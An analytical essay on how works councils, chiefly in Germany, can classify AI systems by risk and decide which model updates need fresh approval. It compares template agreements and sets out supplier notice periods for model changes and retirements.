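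Even a simple question on a form, such as whether an AI system processes employee data, can be hard to answer. Heidelberg Materials uses AI to control its cement kilns. Grasy and colleagues write that the company's current AI systems process no employee data, but also that the systems can compare how individual control-room operators run the kilns. If the company can match these comparisons with the shift rota, it has data on each operator's performance. A manager who thinks of employee data as names and salaries would still answer "no" in good faith.

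### Why the first classification is often wrong

Every scheme, including IBM's, begins with information from the employer. At IBM, the works council decides only after the employer has answered. The department that wants a system usually fills in the form. It knows the work best, but it also wants to start soon, and a lower risk category means a shorter wait. It can get one without lying, by describing the use it has in mind today and leaving out everything else the product can do.

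The employer may also know little about the system. Ernesto Klengel, who wrote the legal chapter of the study by Grasy and colleagues, argues that not knowing how a purchased AI system works doesn't excuse an employer, which must get the information from the supplier. But suppliers guard this information as a trade secret. Gehrmann and colleagues, writing from the employers' side, point out that the employer must hand over existing documents but has no legal duty to create new ones. An agreed profile settles part of this dispute, because the employer has promised to produce at least that document. The parties can add a rule that an unanswered question moves the system into a higher risk category, which gives the employer a reason to press the supplier for an answer before signing the contract.

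If the employer marks a harmless translation program red, somebody will soon complain about the delay, but if it marks a risky system green, nobody may notice for years. The works council should therefore check some green systems at random. If five of 130 green profiles are seriously wrong and the committee examines 20 of the 130 thoroughly, it has a 57% chance of finding at least one of the five. Departments would also know that somebody might read their forms closely.

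General-purpose assistants are difficult to classify by risk because they have so many uses, and a better form cannot solve this problem. A payroll program calculates pay, but an assistant based on a language model can do almost anything that involves text, from translating a manual to comparing employees. If the parties classify assistants by their most dangerous possible use, every one becomes red and the sorting saves no time. If they classify them by the employer's intended use, most end up green or yellow, but the category is correct only as long as everyone keeps to that use.

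### From drafting emails to ranking applicants

The insurance company registers its email assistant in March. The profile lists the assistant's purpose as drafting replies to customers and its data as customers' emails and policy terms. Because the assistant stores what clerks type, the parties mark it yellow. The AI committee approves it on condition that nobody uses the stored text to assess clerks.

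In September the company advertises six jobs and receives 180 applications. A recruiter uploads them all to the assistant and asks it to rank them by suitability. The recruiter reads the top 20 and rejects the other 160. The assistant itself has not changed since March.

In the traffic-light scheme, the assistant is now red and needs the central works council's approval. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, the insurer also becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act, because using a general-purpose assistant to evaluate applicants changes the assistant's purpose. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, such a provider must set up risk management, test the system and ensure that people can supervise it. Many employers don't know this. A works agreement can require a new classification regardless of when the Act's rules take effect.

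In IBM's scheme, the category depends on how the recruiter uses the ranking. If the recruiter reads all 180 applications and uses the ranking as a second opinion, the assistant supports a human decision and probably belongs in category 3 or 4. In this case, nobody read the 160 rejected applications, so the assistant effectively made the decision for those people, which points to the banned category 5. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a similar test in EU data protection law, where a decision counts as fully automated unless a person checks whether the result is correct and plausible and then makes their own decision. The category can therefore change if a busy recruiter stops reading the applications, even when the assistant's purpose stays the same.

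The works council may also have a separate right of approval under section 95. If the recruiter tells the assistant to prefer applicants with insurance training and without gaps in their CVs, and applies these preferences to every applicant, the council can argue that they are selection guidelines, which need its approval. The works council at Siemens relied on section 95 in the dispute over the apprentice software, because the Act allows only a few grounds for objecting to an individual appointment.

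All these rights depend on someone reporting the new use. Under a procedure like Telekom's, the works council could use its veto because the assistant no longer matches its profile, but it would first have to learn of the new use. The recruiter may never have seen the profile. Seibold and Grasy report that even at IBM, members of development teams often don't know which matters are subject to co-determination, and a recruiter at an insurance company is unlikely to know more.

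At DuPont's German company, the works council receives a quarterly report on the analyses the employer has run in the personnel system, and asks the people responsible whenever a purpose is unclear. This is a partial remedy for conventional software, and it works because such a system produces identifiable reports. The nearest equivalent for an AI assistant is its usage logs, which raise the monitoring problem again.

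Registering uses as well as systems is more practical. The insurer's entry would then read "assistant, for drafting replies to customers", and the approval would cover only that use. Users would see the permitted and excluded purposes when they open the program, so the recruiter would at least know that ranking applicants needs a new profile. But forty assistants with five uses each would need 200 profiles, more than Telekom's committee handles in its fullest meetings.

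Advance approval can reduce this number if the parties define groups of uses. The works council at Siemens already distinguishes AI that affects employees directly, such as software for analysing staff, from AI for technical tasks such as quality control, which may affect them indirectly by making their work more intense. The insurer could make a similar distinction: one approval would cover drafting, translating and searching manuals for all assistants, while every use that compares or assesses people would need its own profile.

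## Deciding which changes need fresh approval

Suppliers change approved systems more often than a works council can review them. *IT mitbestimmen in dynamischen Unternehmenswelten* (Bargmann 2023), a study of IT agreements at four organisations, reports that cloud customers usually face two version changes a year for each application. A company with 150 applications would face 300 a year, more than one per working day. The parties therefore need a rule for separating material changes, which need fresh approval, from changes that the old approval still covers. The Works Constitution Act doesn't supply one, since section 87 doesn't mention updates.

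### Four template agreements

Employers get the most freedom under bayme vbm's *Betriebsvereinbarung Nutzung von KI-Systemen* (2025), a template from the employers' associations of Bavaria's metal and electrical industry. An agreement on an AI system normally covers its updates. The employer informs the works council about them and may just pass on the supplier's description. The employer needn't mention pure security and stability updates but must always announce substantive new modules. The two sides need a new agreement only if an update fundamentally changes something relevant to co-determination. That includes anything that gives the council a right under the Act and anything on which the parties have already agreed substantive rules.

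This works well for most updates, which nobody wants to discuss. But the word "fundamentally" is hard to apply to a series of small changes. Suppose the insurance company's assistant may report each team's average response time once a month. One update makes the report weekly, the next daily and a third hourly. None of these steps looks fundamental, but together they turn a management statistic into constant supervision of a team. The template doesn't specify whether the employer should compare an update with the previous version or with the version the works council accepted, and only the second comparison would catch the hourly report.

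Grasy's guide for the metalworkers' union is much stricter about new systems. The IT department must send the works council a system profile in good time before it introduces, extends or changes a system. The council has four weeks to say whether it needs more information but no deadline for its consent, and nobody may put a new system into live use until both sides have signed the profile. But the guide has a large exemption for changes. The council's consent counts as given if an adaptation does not change the type or extent of the processing of employees' personal data. The council may ask for the current version number so that it can check afterwards, but this only lets it see that something has changed, not what.

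The exemption fits badly with Grasy's own warning that lists of data and access rights are often no longer enough for AI, and with the advice to look instead at how a system affects employees' pay, prospects, health and personal rights. An update that doubled the pace of work without using any new data would still get automatic consent.

Ranft and Wannöffel explain in their commentary that an AI system can keep changing while people use it, so nobody can settle its effects once and for all when the company introduces it. But under their clauses, the employer fills in the documents before buying an AI application, and the parties decide before anyone starts using it. No clause specifies when an update reopens that decision. If the joint AI commission finds that a system carries no risk, the parties take no further steps under the agreement.

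The template contains most of the parts for a change clause. It requires the employer to tell the works council early about all changes to processes, and to oblige AI suppliers by contract to document every modification and update. Ranft and Wannöffel want these records so that the employer can hold the supplier liable for damage. An added sentence requiring the employer to pass the records to the AI commission would make them useful for co-determination as well.

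FORBA's *Betriebsvereinbarung über die Einführung und Anwendung von Microsoft 365* (2026), a template from a labour research institute in Vienna, uses an expiry date as its main safeguard. Because Microsoft keeps extending the product, the agreement covers only the components that the employer has recorded in a checklist, and it runs for 12 months. It renews for another 12 only if nothing has changed that would allow wider processing of personal data. The employer must inform the works council before adding an app or service, and must report significant changes without being asked. A joint working group meets at least twice a year.

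An employer that does nothing keeps its permission under the Bavarian template but may lose the agreement after a year under FORBA's, which gives it a reason to raise changes itself. FORBA's wording also covers more changes than Grasy's, because it depends on what an update makes possible and not only on what the company does with it. The drawback is frequent renegotiation, since Microsoft 365 changes so much that the condition for automatic renewal will probably fail in most years.

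The earlier edition, FORBA's *Betriebsvereinbarung über die Einführung und Anwendung von Microsoft 365* (2022), has the same expiry date and practically the same change clauses. The checklist for the standard Office package has since grown from 38 to 53 entries, partly because Microsoft renamed some components and split others. FORBA also expanded the rules on log data, from a single exception for checking licences to six permitted purposes, including the rather vague "optimisation of the system". The most important addition is a section on AI, written with Microsoft's Copilot assistants in mind. The employer must involve the works council when it introduces AI that processes employees' data, and consult it beforehand when the AI affects how people work. These duties concern the introduction of AI, and if Microsoft puts a different model behind a Copilot function that the company already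 uses, no new app or service appears in the checklist.

### The four tests

The templates use four tests for a material change. The parties can check whether the system has new functions, processes new personal data, serves a new purpose or has a new effect on employees. No template states all four tests in its change clause.

| Test | Who usually answers first | On what information | Who suffers from a wrong "no" |
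|---|---|---|---|
| New functions | IT department | The supplier's release notes | Employees, if the function can monitor them |
| New personal data | IT department or data protection officer | Lists of data and interfaces | The people whose data the system processes |
| New purpose | The department that uses the system | Its own account of what it does | The people whom the system now assesses, and the employer if new legal duties apply |
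| New effect on employees | Managers, then the works council | Forecasts, and later experience | Employees whose work gets harder or less secure |

As with the first classification, someone on the employer's side usually decides first whether a change needs fresh approval. That person has reason to lean towards "no", while employees suffer most if that answer is wrong. Agreements can correct this by penalising the employer for a wrong "no". Under FORBA's template, for example, an employer that collects performance data without following the agreed procedure may not use it as evidence for measures against staff, except in criminal matters.

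The function test is the easiest to apply because suppliers like to advertise new functions. It works poorly when a function arrives unannounced or when employees build it themselves. Bargmann describes "citizen developers", employees without programming skills who automate their own work with tools such as Microsoft's Power Apps. Most of the applications they build need no consent, but some process colleagues' data. It is unclear who should check, and the works council usually doesn't hear about these applications.

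The data test is less objective than it looks, because a system can do new things with old data. Bargmann points out that analysis tools such as Microsoft's Power BI can combine data from a company's accounting and sales systems. Separate agreements on the two systems protect employees only as long as the data stay where they are. He adds that people can often no longer tell from a piece of data whether it is sensitive, because that depends on what somebody might use it for. For example, a security team might use login times to look for intruders, but a manager could use them to check whether someone starts work late.

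A purpose test needs a narrowly described purpose. If the insurer had written "support customer service" on its form, almost any later use would fit. bayme vbm advises employers to describe purposes in as much detail as possible and rejects "to ensure IT security" as too vague. FORBA's 2022 form for individual components also has an optional field for what the company does not intend.

The effect test comes closest to what employees care about, but it is the hardest to apply in advance. Nobody can experience an update's effects until it is running, so beforehand the parties have to rely on a forecast by the people who want the update.

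Public universities show how to combine such tests with different levels of review. Hochschule Wismar's *IT-Rahmendienstvereinbarung* (2026) covers significant changes and extensions to systems that process staff data or could monitor staff. Universität Oldenburg's *Erläuterungen zur IT-Rahmen-DV* (2026) divides changes further, into trivial cases and significant changes of level 1 or 2. For trivial cases and level 1, the department submits a description and a checklist, and the personnel office notifies the staff council, the public-sector counterpart of a works council. The council therefore learns even of changes that the department considers trivial and can object if it disagrees. This requires more paperwork than the Bavarian exemption, but the staff council sees the borderline cases as well as the employer.

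### A change at Humboldt University

Humboldt University in Berlin has drawn the whole route for a change to a running system. Suppose its IT service wants to connect a help-desk program to an archive of old enquiries. In Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Schematische Darstellung von Änderungen im regulären Echtbetrieb*, the change goes through roughly these steps:

1. The IT service or the department responsible defines the change. It prepares a record of how the system processes personal data, a description of the system and a security plan.
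2. The data protection officer gives an opinion and may ask for more time or set conditions.
3. The representatives of severely disabled employees test whether the changed system is accessible and give their own opinion.
4. A member of the university's executive board opens the formal procedure and asks the staff council to exercise its right of co-determination. The council receives the documents together with both opinions.
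5. The department and the staff council discuss the substance, and the staff council decides.
6. The department meets any remaining conditions, informs the employees concerned, arranges training and support, and puts the change into operation.
7. The university evaluates how the system runs.

The procedure involves people who know things the IT service may not. A programmer can easily overlook that a redesigned menu no longer works with a screen reader, but the disability representatives would notice at once. The documents would also show the new connection to the archive. In a chart of all phases of an IT project, Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin lists interface specifications among the required documents whenever a system connects to another.

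In the chart for changes, the participants check at three points whether they have conditions to fulfil, but they never check whether the change is large enough to need the procedure. Somebody must have decided this before the first step, most likely in the department that wants the change.

The staff council's own brochure partly defines which changes need fresh approval. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin (2021), the council's consent is needed for changes comparable in scope to an introduction, for new or changed working methods in information technology, and for changes or extensions of networks. The rule on working methods is useful for AI because it depends on a change's effect, and a new model can alter how people work without adding a menu item. The university could cover the remaining cases with little effort by having departments list the changes they considered too small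 to need consent, with one line of reasons for each. The staff council could then check a few entries at random.

### Rules that outlast the software

Rules that don't name a product, like the British ban on measuring employees' work, can reduce the number of fresh approvals. Product names go out of date quickly. The Bavarian template of July 2025 still bans the public version of "Microsoft Bing Chat", a name that Microsoft dropped in 2023. An employee who uses the same service under its new name, Copilot, could argue in good faith that the ban doesn't cover it.

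The group works council at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, negotiated a framework agreement on digital communication and collaboration that avoids this problem. Bargmann reports that because the software changes so often, the agreement's principles now refer to the functions and tasks the software is supposed to support, and no longer to a particular IT system. The agreement also guarantees employees regular training, some of it in person, which they need even more when the software keeps changing.

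One company might agree that "the status history in Skype for Business stays off", and another that "nobody may use information about when colleagues are online to check their working hours". If both companies move to Microsoft Teams, the first rule refers to a setting in a program they no longer use, while the second applies to Teams from the first day.

A rule of this kind covers what employees may do with any future product, but it doesn't alert anyone to a change. It also depends on different programs performing a function in much the same way. This is nearly true of chat software, since a message has the same words in Skype and in Teams, but two AI models may sort the same emails quite differently.

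### Legal duties to consult about changes

The law sometimes requires consultation when a system changes. Article 13 of the EU's Platform Work Directive applies to companies that organise work through an app or website, such as delivery services. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems, or to change their use substantially. The representatives may choose an expert to help them if they need one. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's costs, as long as they are proportionate.

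As with German consultation rights, the platform can go ahead after hearing the objections. The duty also applies only when the platform changes how it uses the system. If a delivery company replaces the model that distributes orders but still uses the new one for that purpose, it can argue that the use hasn't changed, though riders who suddenly get fewer orders would disagree. Article 9 helps them somewhat, because it obliges platforms to inform workers before making changes that affect working conditions, the organisation of work or the monitoring of performance.

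For most employees, who don't work for platforms, the EU's general 2002 directive on information and consultation covers decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation or contractual relations. It leaves open whether a software update can be such a decision. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management, meaning software that directs, monitors or assesses workers. Under that law, employers would have to consult workers' representatives about both new systems and updates that directly affect matters such as pay or working time.

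In December 2025 the Commission began consulting employers' organisations and unions on a Quality Jobs Act, including on algorithmic management, and it scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on any proposal before it becomes law, so for now employers and works councils have to decide themselves which updates need fresh approval.

### Applying the tests to AI

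The four tests catch some changes to the insurer's email assistant easily and others hardly at all.

| Change | New functions? | New personal data? | New purpose? | New effect on employees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Often none | No | No | Unknown until somebody compares the results |
| The insurer fine-tunes the model on its fastest clerks' emails | None planned | Yes, the emails become training data | No for the assistant, yes for the emails | Possible, if the drafts set a faster pace for everyone |
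| An administrator connects the log of who answered which email | Yes, reports on individual clerks | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, monitoring becomes possible |
| A team leader has the assistant list each clerk's weaknesses | No | No, it already had the emails | Yes | Yes |

The new connection is the easiest case, because three of the tests cover it and the administrator knows exactly what has changed. The appraisals show why an agreement needs a purpose test. Under Grasy's exemption, an employer could claim that the type and extent of data processing hadn't changed, since the assistant still reads the same emails. The claim would be weak, because assessing a person is a different type of processing from drafting a reply, but without an explicit purpose test the parties would have to argue about it.

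Fine-tuning meets the data test only when the training material comes from the company's own staff. If the supplier fine-tunes the model on material from elsewhere, the insurer processes no new data, and the change looks just like replacing the model.

### When only the results change

A replacement model can pass all four tests and still considerably affect employees. Suppose the assistant also sorts incoming emails into ordinary and difficult ones, and the works council has approved this so that the insurer can share out the work fairly. An ordinary email counts as one point and a difficult one as two, and each clerk gets 60 points' worth a day.

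On a typical day Ms Weber receives 50 emails, of which the approved model classes ten as difficult. The 40 ordinary emails count as 40 points and the ten difficult ones as 20, so she has her full 60. Then the supplier replaces the model. The new one would class only four of the same 50 emails as difficult, so they would count as 46 plus 8, or 54 points. Ms Weber therefore gets six more ordinary emails to bring her back to 60. She now answers 56 emails a day instead of 50, 12% more, although the emails that used to count as difficult are no easier.

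The assistant already sorted emails, so it has no new function, and it reads the same data for the same purpose. On the effect test, the insurer will again write that the assistant "influences the distribution of work", which is true of both models. The test could reveal the change only if somebody measured the size of the effect, and none of the templates requires this for an update. The bayme vbm template comes closest, with an optional heading on continuous evaluation of an AI system, for instance by examining its output, but it doesn't connect the results to the need for a new agreement.

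Totals can also hide the change. Suppose the old and new models each class 200 of the same 1,000 emails as difficult, but 80 of the new model's 200 are emails the old model did not class as difficult. Then 80 emails have moved into the difficult class and 80 have moved out, so 160 results have changed. A manager who compares only the totals will report that the update made no difference, even though some clerks will have more work and others less, depending on which emails they usually get.

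The parties therefore need a fifth test, for changed results. A clause could read as follows:

> 1. A change is also material if the system produces considerably different results for the same cases and these results affect employees, even if its functions, data and purpose remain the same.
> 2. Before the employer replaces or fine-tunes a model or changes its standing instructions, it runs the approved version twice and the new version once on the same 1,000 cases. If it learns of the change only afterwards, it makes the comparison without delay. The employer and the works council choose the cases together and remove personal data from them.
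> 3. The employer counts how many individual results differ. The change is material if the new version differs from the approved version's first run at least five percentage points more often than the approved version's two runs differ from each other.
> 4. The same limit applies separately to each type of case listed in the annex.
> 5. If the employer can no longer run the approved version, it uses stored results from that version. If it has none, the change counts as material.

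The approved version has to be run a second time because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Ranft and Wannöffel already note in their template that chance plays a part in AI results and that nobody can reproduce them exactly. If the approved version gives different answers for 40 of the 1,000 emails on its second run, it differs from itself in 4% of cases. The new version differs from it in 16%, which is 12 percentage points more, so the insurer needs fresh approval. If the new version had differed in only 6% of cases, the insurer could have gone ahead without asking anyone.

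Counting each type of case separately protects small groups. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 emails are in Turkish and the new model moves all of them from difficult to ordinary. This adds only three percentage points to the overall difference, but it changes the whole working day for the two clerks who answer those emails. But with only 30 emails, two changed results amount to almost seven percentage points, so the parties should test at least a few hundred of each type. They should list types of email, not names of clerks, or the test would produce data on individuals.

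The parties can negotiate the figure of five percentage points. A lower limit suits a system that influences promotions, and a higher one suits a system that distributes routine work. They can leave out the clause for a tool that translates manuals, because its results hardly affect employees. The test can't show whether the new results are better or worse. If the old model sorted the emails badly, the works council may be glad to approve its replacement, and it would do so knowing about the change.

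Employers have some reason to accept such a clause, because they can replace a model without negotiations whenever the difference stays below the limit, and they have a number to show if the works council complains later. The word "fundamentally" in the Bavarian template does not provide that certainty. In return, the insurer has to prepare a set of test cases once, renew it occasionally, and use some computing time for each comparison.

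A works council probably can't force an employer to accept the whole clause. The council has enforceable rights under section 87 if a change in results makes new monitoring possible or endangers employees' health. Those rights are less certain if the new model only distributes work differently, and the clause may then count as voluntary. In that case, the parties should agree that the clause continues to apply after termination. The EU's AI Act doesn't determine when a works council must consent, because its concept of a "substantial modification" serves the safety of high-risk products.

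## Getting notice of updates that the supplier controls

An employer needs to learn of a new model early enough to compare it with the approved one before staff start using it. When the software runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier decides when to make a change and how much to tell customers about it.

### From occasional releases to continual updates

Office software used to change when a company installed a new version. The IT department either planned a laborious move from Office 2013 to Office 2016 or skipped that version and waited for Office 2019. The works council could examine the new version during the move.

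Suppliers have since moved from selling versions to selling subscriptions, and they now update the software continually, a practice known as "evergreen" IT. Bargmann describes advantages for customers, who avoid installation projects and no longer have incompatible versions side by side. But customers can no longer decide when to use which version.

The works council is in an even weaker position, because it negotiates with management and has no rights against the supplier. At Procter & Gamble, which has about 270 IT projects a year, a new or changed IT system goes live only after the works council's data committee has approved it. This approval step can hold back software that the company installs itself, but not updates that a supplier makes on its own servers.

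### One notice on its way to the works council

Suppose the insurance company uses a cloud email program, and the supplier plans a function that shows each team which emails are overdue. In January the supplier puts a "smarter inbox" on its public roadmap for the second quarter. The works council can ask about it but has nothing to review yet, because suppliers fix the final content of a release only a few weeks before launch, as Bargmann explains. Sometimes they can't fix it earlier. *Microsoft modernising M365 change management*, a blog post by ChangePilot, which sells help with such updates, points out that it is hard to give 30 days' notice of a feature that somebody thought of 60 days ago.

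Thirty days before the launch, the supplier posts the details in its portal for administrators. Only the system's administrators receive the notice. The personnel department, which used to inform the works council, receives nothing, so this is a second point at which the information fails to reach the council.

In the insurer's case, the administrator reads the notice on day 5 and assumes the function is a harmless convenience. On day 12 the head of IT mentions it to the personnel department, which informs the works council on day 15. The function goes live on day 30. If the council has six weeks for its review, as Telekom's did under its old procedure, it finishes on day 57. By then, although nobody has tried to hide anything, the clerks have been using the function for almost four weeks.

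### Getting the notice to the right people

The second break is easy to repair. In Microsoft 365, notices appear in the Message center, which most administrators can read. According to Microsoft, a company can also give other people the "Message center reader" role, which lets them read the notices without administrator powers. The company can also have a weekly digest, in English only, sent to two additional email addresses. A works agreement can require the employer to set this up for the council, which then learns of the function on day 0 instead of day 15.

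The council would then have a lot to read. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 change challenge* reports an average of 198 new notices a month, plus up to 150 revisions of earlier ones. At 21 working days a month, that is more than nine new notices a day.

Microsoft rates the relevance of each notice mainly by whether the change could disrupt work and how heavily the company uses the program. A new report on individual employees in a little-used program could therefore get the lowest rating. In its guide to managing changes, Microsoft also advises customers to evaluate only high-impact changes and let most updates through with minimal review. This is sensible advice for an IT department, but a works council needs its own definition of high impact.

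Fritsch (2025), in *Die wunderbare Welt von Microsoft und wie der Betriebsrat sie mitgestalten kann*, a guide from the Austrian union GPA, suggests five questions about each update:

1. Does it affect how the system stores employees' data?
2. Does it affect how anyone can analyse these data to monitor performance or behaviour?
3. Does it change how people organise their work or work together?
4. Do employees need new skills or training?
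5. Are the administrator's settings still the same as before the last update?

If an agreement requires the employer to keep a function switched off, somebody has to check that updates haven't switched it back on, which is easy to forget. One works councillor told Fritsch that an update is like a supermarket rearranging its shelves just after you have learned where everything is.

The administrator could answer the questions for every new notice and forward those with at least one "yes". At two minutes each, this would take less than 20 minutes a day. But the administrator would then decide what the works council sees, so the council should keep its own access to the notices and occasionally check the ones that weren't forwarded.

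### Delaying the update

Even if the works council reads the notice on day 0, its six-week review ends on day 42, 12 days after the launch. The employer has to delay the update for the review to finish first.

Since spring 2026, companies have been able to delay some changes. Microsoft lets them choose between early access to new features, standard release and deferred release, starting with its AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot (Microsoft, 2026). Deferred release delays eligible major features by 30 days. If it applied to the insurer's new function, the launch would move to day 60. The council would then finish its review 18 days before the launch if it read the notice on day 0, or three days before if the notice again took 15 days to arrive. But standard release is the default, so an employer gets no delay unless it chooses deferred release.

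Fritsch also recommends early access, in which a small test group tries updates in a protected area before everyone else gets them and then discusses the results with the works council. Fritsch advises the council to claim a seat in the group. Only a few companies have agreed on early access, though it would help when notices are vague, because the testers can see what an update does.

### Telekom's section on supplier updates

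Deutsche Telekom's July 2021 agreement on digital collaboration has a separate section on updates that Telekom cannot influence, for cases where the supplier's timetable doesn't fit the deadlines for involving the works council. According to Bargmann, Telekom may then provisionally continue to use the system under the general rules of its IT framework agreement, but the two sides must deal with any new function without delay. A standing working group, with three members from each side, prepares the necessary rules.

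Under this section, a late notice from a supplier no longer puts Telekom in breach of its own deadlines, though it doesn't give anyone earlier notice. Without the section, Telekom would break the agreement every time a supplier moved too fast for it to meet the deadlines, and both sides would soon stop taking them seriously.

The works council's own training material classes a version change as uncritical if neither the functions nor the data processing changes. This criterion could cause trouble with AI, because the replacement model that increased Ms Weber's workload would count as uncritical.

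### Schaeffler's version register

Schaeffler, which makes parts for vehicles and machines and has more than 30,000 employees in Germany, uses a different method. EU data protection law requires every employer to keep a register of how it processes personal data, including the purposes, the types of data and the deletion periods. Bargmann reports that most companies treat this as a formality and keep registers with little detail. Schaeffler's register is very detailed and also records the version of each piece of software. The works council has access to the register, so if the council approved version 5 and the register lists version 7, it knows to ask what has changed.

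The council can notice an update in the register even if nobody forwarded the supplier's message, but by then employees are probably already using the new version. Schaeffler's IT committee meets about ten times a year, so another five weeks may pass before it discusses the change. It already deals with six to ten IT systems at each meeting.

Data protection authorities can impose heavy fines for an incomplete or outdated register, so the employer has its own reason to maintain it. Schaeffler added the version number, though, and the law doesn't require it. A company that copies the idea should therefore write the duty to record the version number into its works agreement. For AI, the entry needs the exact model name and the date of the last change, as well as the product name.

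### Model names that stay fixed and names that move

Software developers usually access an AI model through a programming interface (API). Each request includes a model name, and the choice of name can determine whether the model changes without any action by the company.

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed version for as long as the ID exists. An alias can move from one version to the next. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* describes aliases for its Gemini models that always point to the latest stable version. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that its aliases typically switched to a new version within a week of that version's release, but Anthropic's newer model names stay on one version, even though they contain no date.

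When a supplier can switch an alias to a different model, users may get very little notice. ModelsLab's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview deprecated March 9*, a blog post by an AI vendor, reports that Google announced the withdrawal of a preview model on 26 February 2026, switched the matching "latest" alias to its successor on 6 March, and withdrew the old model on 9 March. If the insurer's assistant had used the alias, its model would have changed eight days after the announcement.

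Microsoft sells access to models from OpenAI and other companies through its Foundry platform. It promises not to change the weights (the numbers learned in training) of a generally available model. Customers with standard access can upgrade as soon as there is a new default version, upgrade only when the old version retires, or never upgrade automatically. If automatic upgrades are off, the assistant stops working on the retirement date. In a support forum answer, *Azure OpenAI GPT40 auto upgrade and retirement*, Microsoft moderator Varshney (2026) describes automatic updating as the default. An employer that has promised its works council notice of new models should check its upgrade setting first.

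A fixed model doesn't guarantee an unchanged product, since a software company can still change the assistant's instructions or data sources.

### How much notice suppliers give

A fixed version lasts only until the supplier retires it. The table compares the published minimum notice periods with the six weeks that Telekom's committee used to have and the three months it takes to get a simpler system approved at Heidelberg Materials, both German companies.

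| Supplier's rule | Minimum notice | After a six-week review | Enough for a three-month approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months | About 20 weeks left | Yes |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | 3 months | About 7 weeks left | Only if it starts at once |
| OpenAI, previews | Sometimes only 2 weeks | 4 weeks short | No |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days | 18 days left | No |
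| Microsoft Foundry, generally available models | 60 days | 18 days left | No |
| Microsoft Foundry, previews | 30 days | 12 days short | No |
| Microsoft 365, major updates that require action | 30 days | 12 days short | No |

The three months at Heidelberg Materials are for new systems, and a change to a familiar one should take less time. But Grasy's guide gives the works council four weeks just to say whether it needs more information. The council could use up almost half of Anthropic's notice period before it started considering the change itself.

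Suppliers also don't always give as much notice as their policies lead customers to expect. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. It gave exactly six months for GPT-5, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its deprecation page doesn't explain why. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows about six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced in 2026. Anthropic's rules allow this, but a works council that had planned for six months' notice would have had about a third of that time.

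Employers can often anticipate a model's retirement before the supplier gives formal notice. When Microsoft launches a generally available model, it normally sets the retirement date 18 months ahead. Anthropic publishes a date before which it will not retire a model, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. The parties can copy these dates into the system profile and plan the next review around them.

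However, customers have to review the replacement, which Microsoft names only 90 to 120 days before the old model retires. Microsoft waits because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best one when customers have to switch. Customers can usually test the replacement for about 90 days through Microsoft's global service, but those with reserved capacity in a particular region may get only about 30 days to test it there.

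Customers sometimes cannot test an update in their own region before they receive it. In March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and automatically moved customers on its standard regional service to GPT-5.1, which that service had not offered before. A company that had chosen the service to keep its data in one region had to test the new model elsewhere or accept it untested.

These lifetimes are short compared with some approval procedures. Claude Opus 4.5 has the date 1 November 2025 in its name and retires on 22 January 2027, less than 15 months later. At Heidelberg Materials, approving a complex system can take eight months. If the company needed that long to approve an assistant based on this model, and started on the first day, it could use the approved version for less than seven months. The employer should therefore propose a successor for review as soon as a suitable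 one is available, rather than wait for the retirement notice.

The retirement date of a fine-tuned model also depends on where it was bought. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models together with their base model, so a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 ends on 14 January 2027. Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions of the same model running until 14 October 2027. If the insurer had trained its assistant through OpenAI's self-service platform, it would also have to find another way to train the successor, because OpenAI is closing that platform to new training jobs on 6 January 2027.

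### What the notices contain

Release notes tell developers what they can now do, which isn't what a works council needs to know. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Changelog* introduced a new cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, with one sentence on its uses and a pointer to the setup instructions. AI companies also publish system cards, which are much longer reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. A system card may show that a model makes fewer factual errors than its predecessor, but it can't show how many of the insurer's emails the model will class as difficult.

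It is less certain that customers of finished office products will hear of a new model. Microsoft promises at least 30 days' notice of major updates to Microsoft 365 that require customers to act. Its examples include changes to people's inboxes, where it stores data and Copilot agents that a company has deployed, but not the replacement of the model behind Copilot. Customers usually don't have to act when the model is replaced, so the promise may not cover it. Microsoft may still announce a replacement, but a works council shouldn't rely on that.

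A supplier's notice periods for its API don't necessarily apply to its finished products. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that when OpenAI announced the end of one GPT-4o variant for developers, a spokesperson said the timetable didn't apply to ChatGPT.

### What the supply contract needs

A works agreement can oblige the employer to announce changes, but the employer can announce only what it knows. To keep its promise, it needs the following terms from its supplier:

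1. The contract names a fixed model version, and the supplier does not replace it before the agreed date.
2. The supplier gives at least ten weeks' notice. This allows one week to forward the notice, two to compare results, six for the works council's review and one in reserve.
3. The notice goes to an address that the employer chooses, which the works council can also read.
4. The old and new versions are available at the same time, so that the employer can compare them.
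5. The notice describes changes to the model, the supplier's standing instructions, the connected tools and the use of data.
6. If the supplier has to make an urgent security change, it reports the change immediately afterwards.

The large suppliers' published terms meet some of these requirements:

| Requirement | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
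| Fixed version | Yes, with dated model names | Yes | Yes, for generally available models | No, only a 30-day delay for some features |
| Ten weeks' notice | Yes, except for previews and urgent cases | No, 60 days | No, 60 days, but the retirement date is public from launch | No, 30 days for some updates |
| Choice of recipient | Email to customers using the model | Email to customers using the model | Yes, through alerts | Yes, through the reader role |
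| Old and new version together | Yes, until shutdown | Yes, until retirement | Usually for about 90 days | Only through a test group, for some features |

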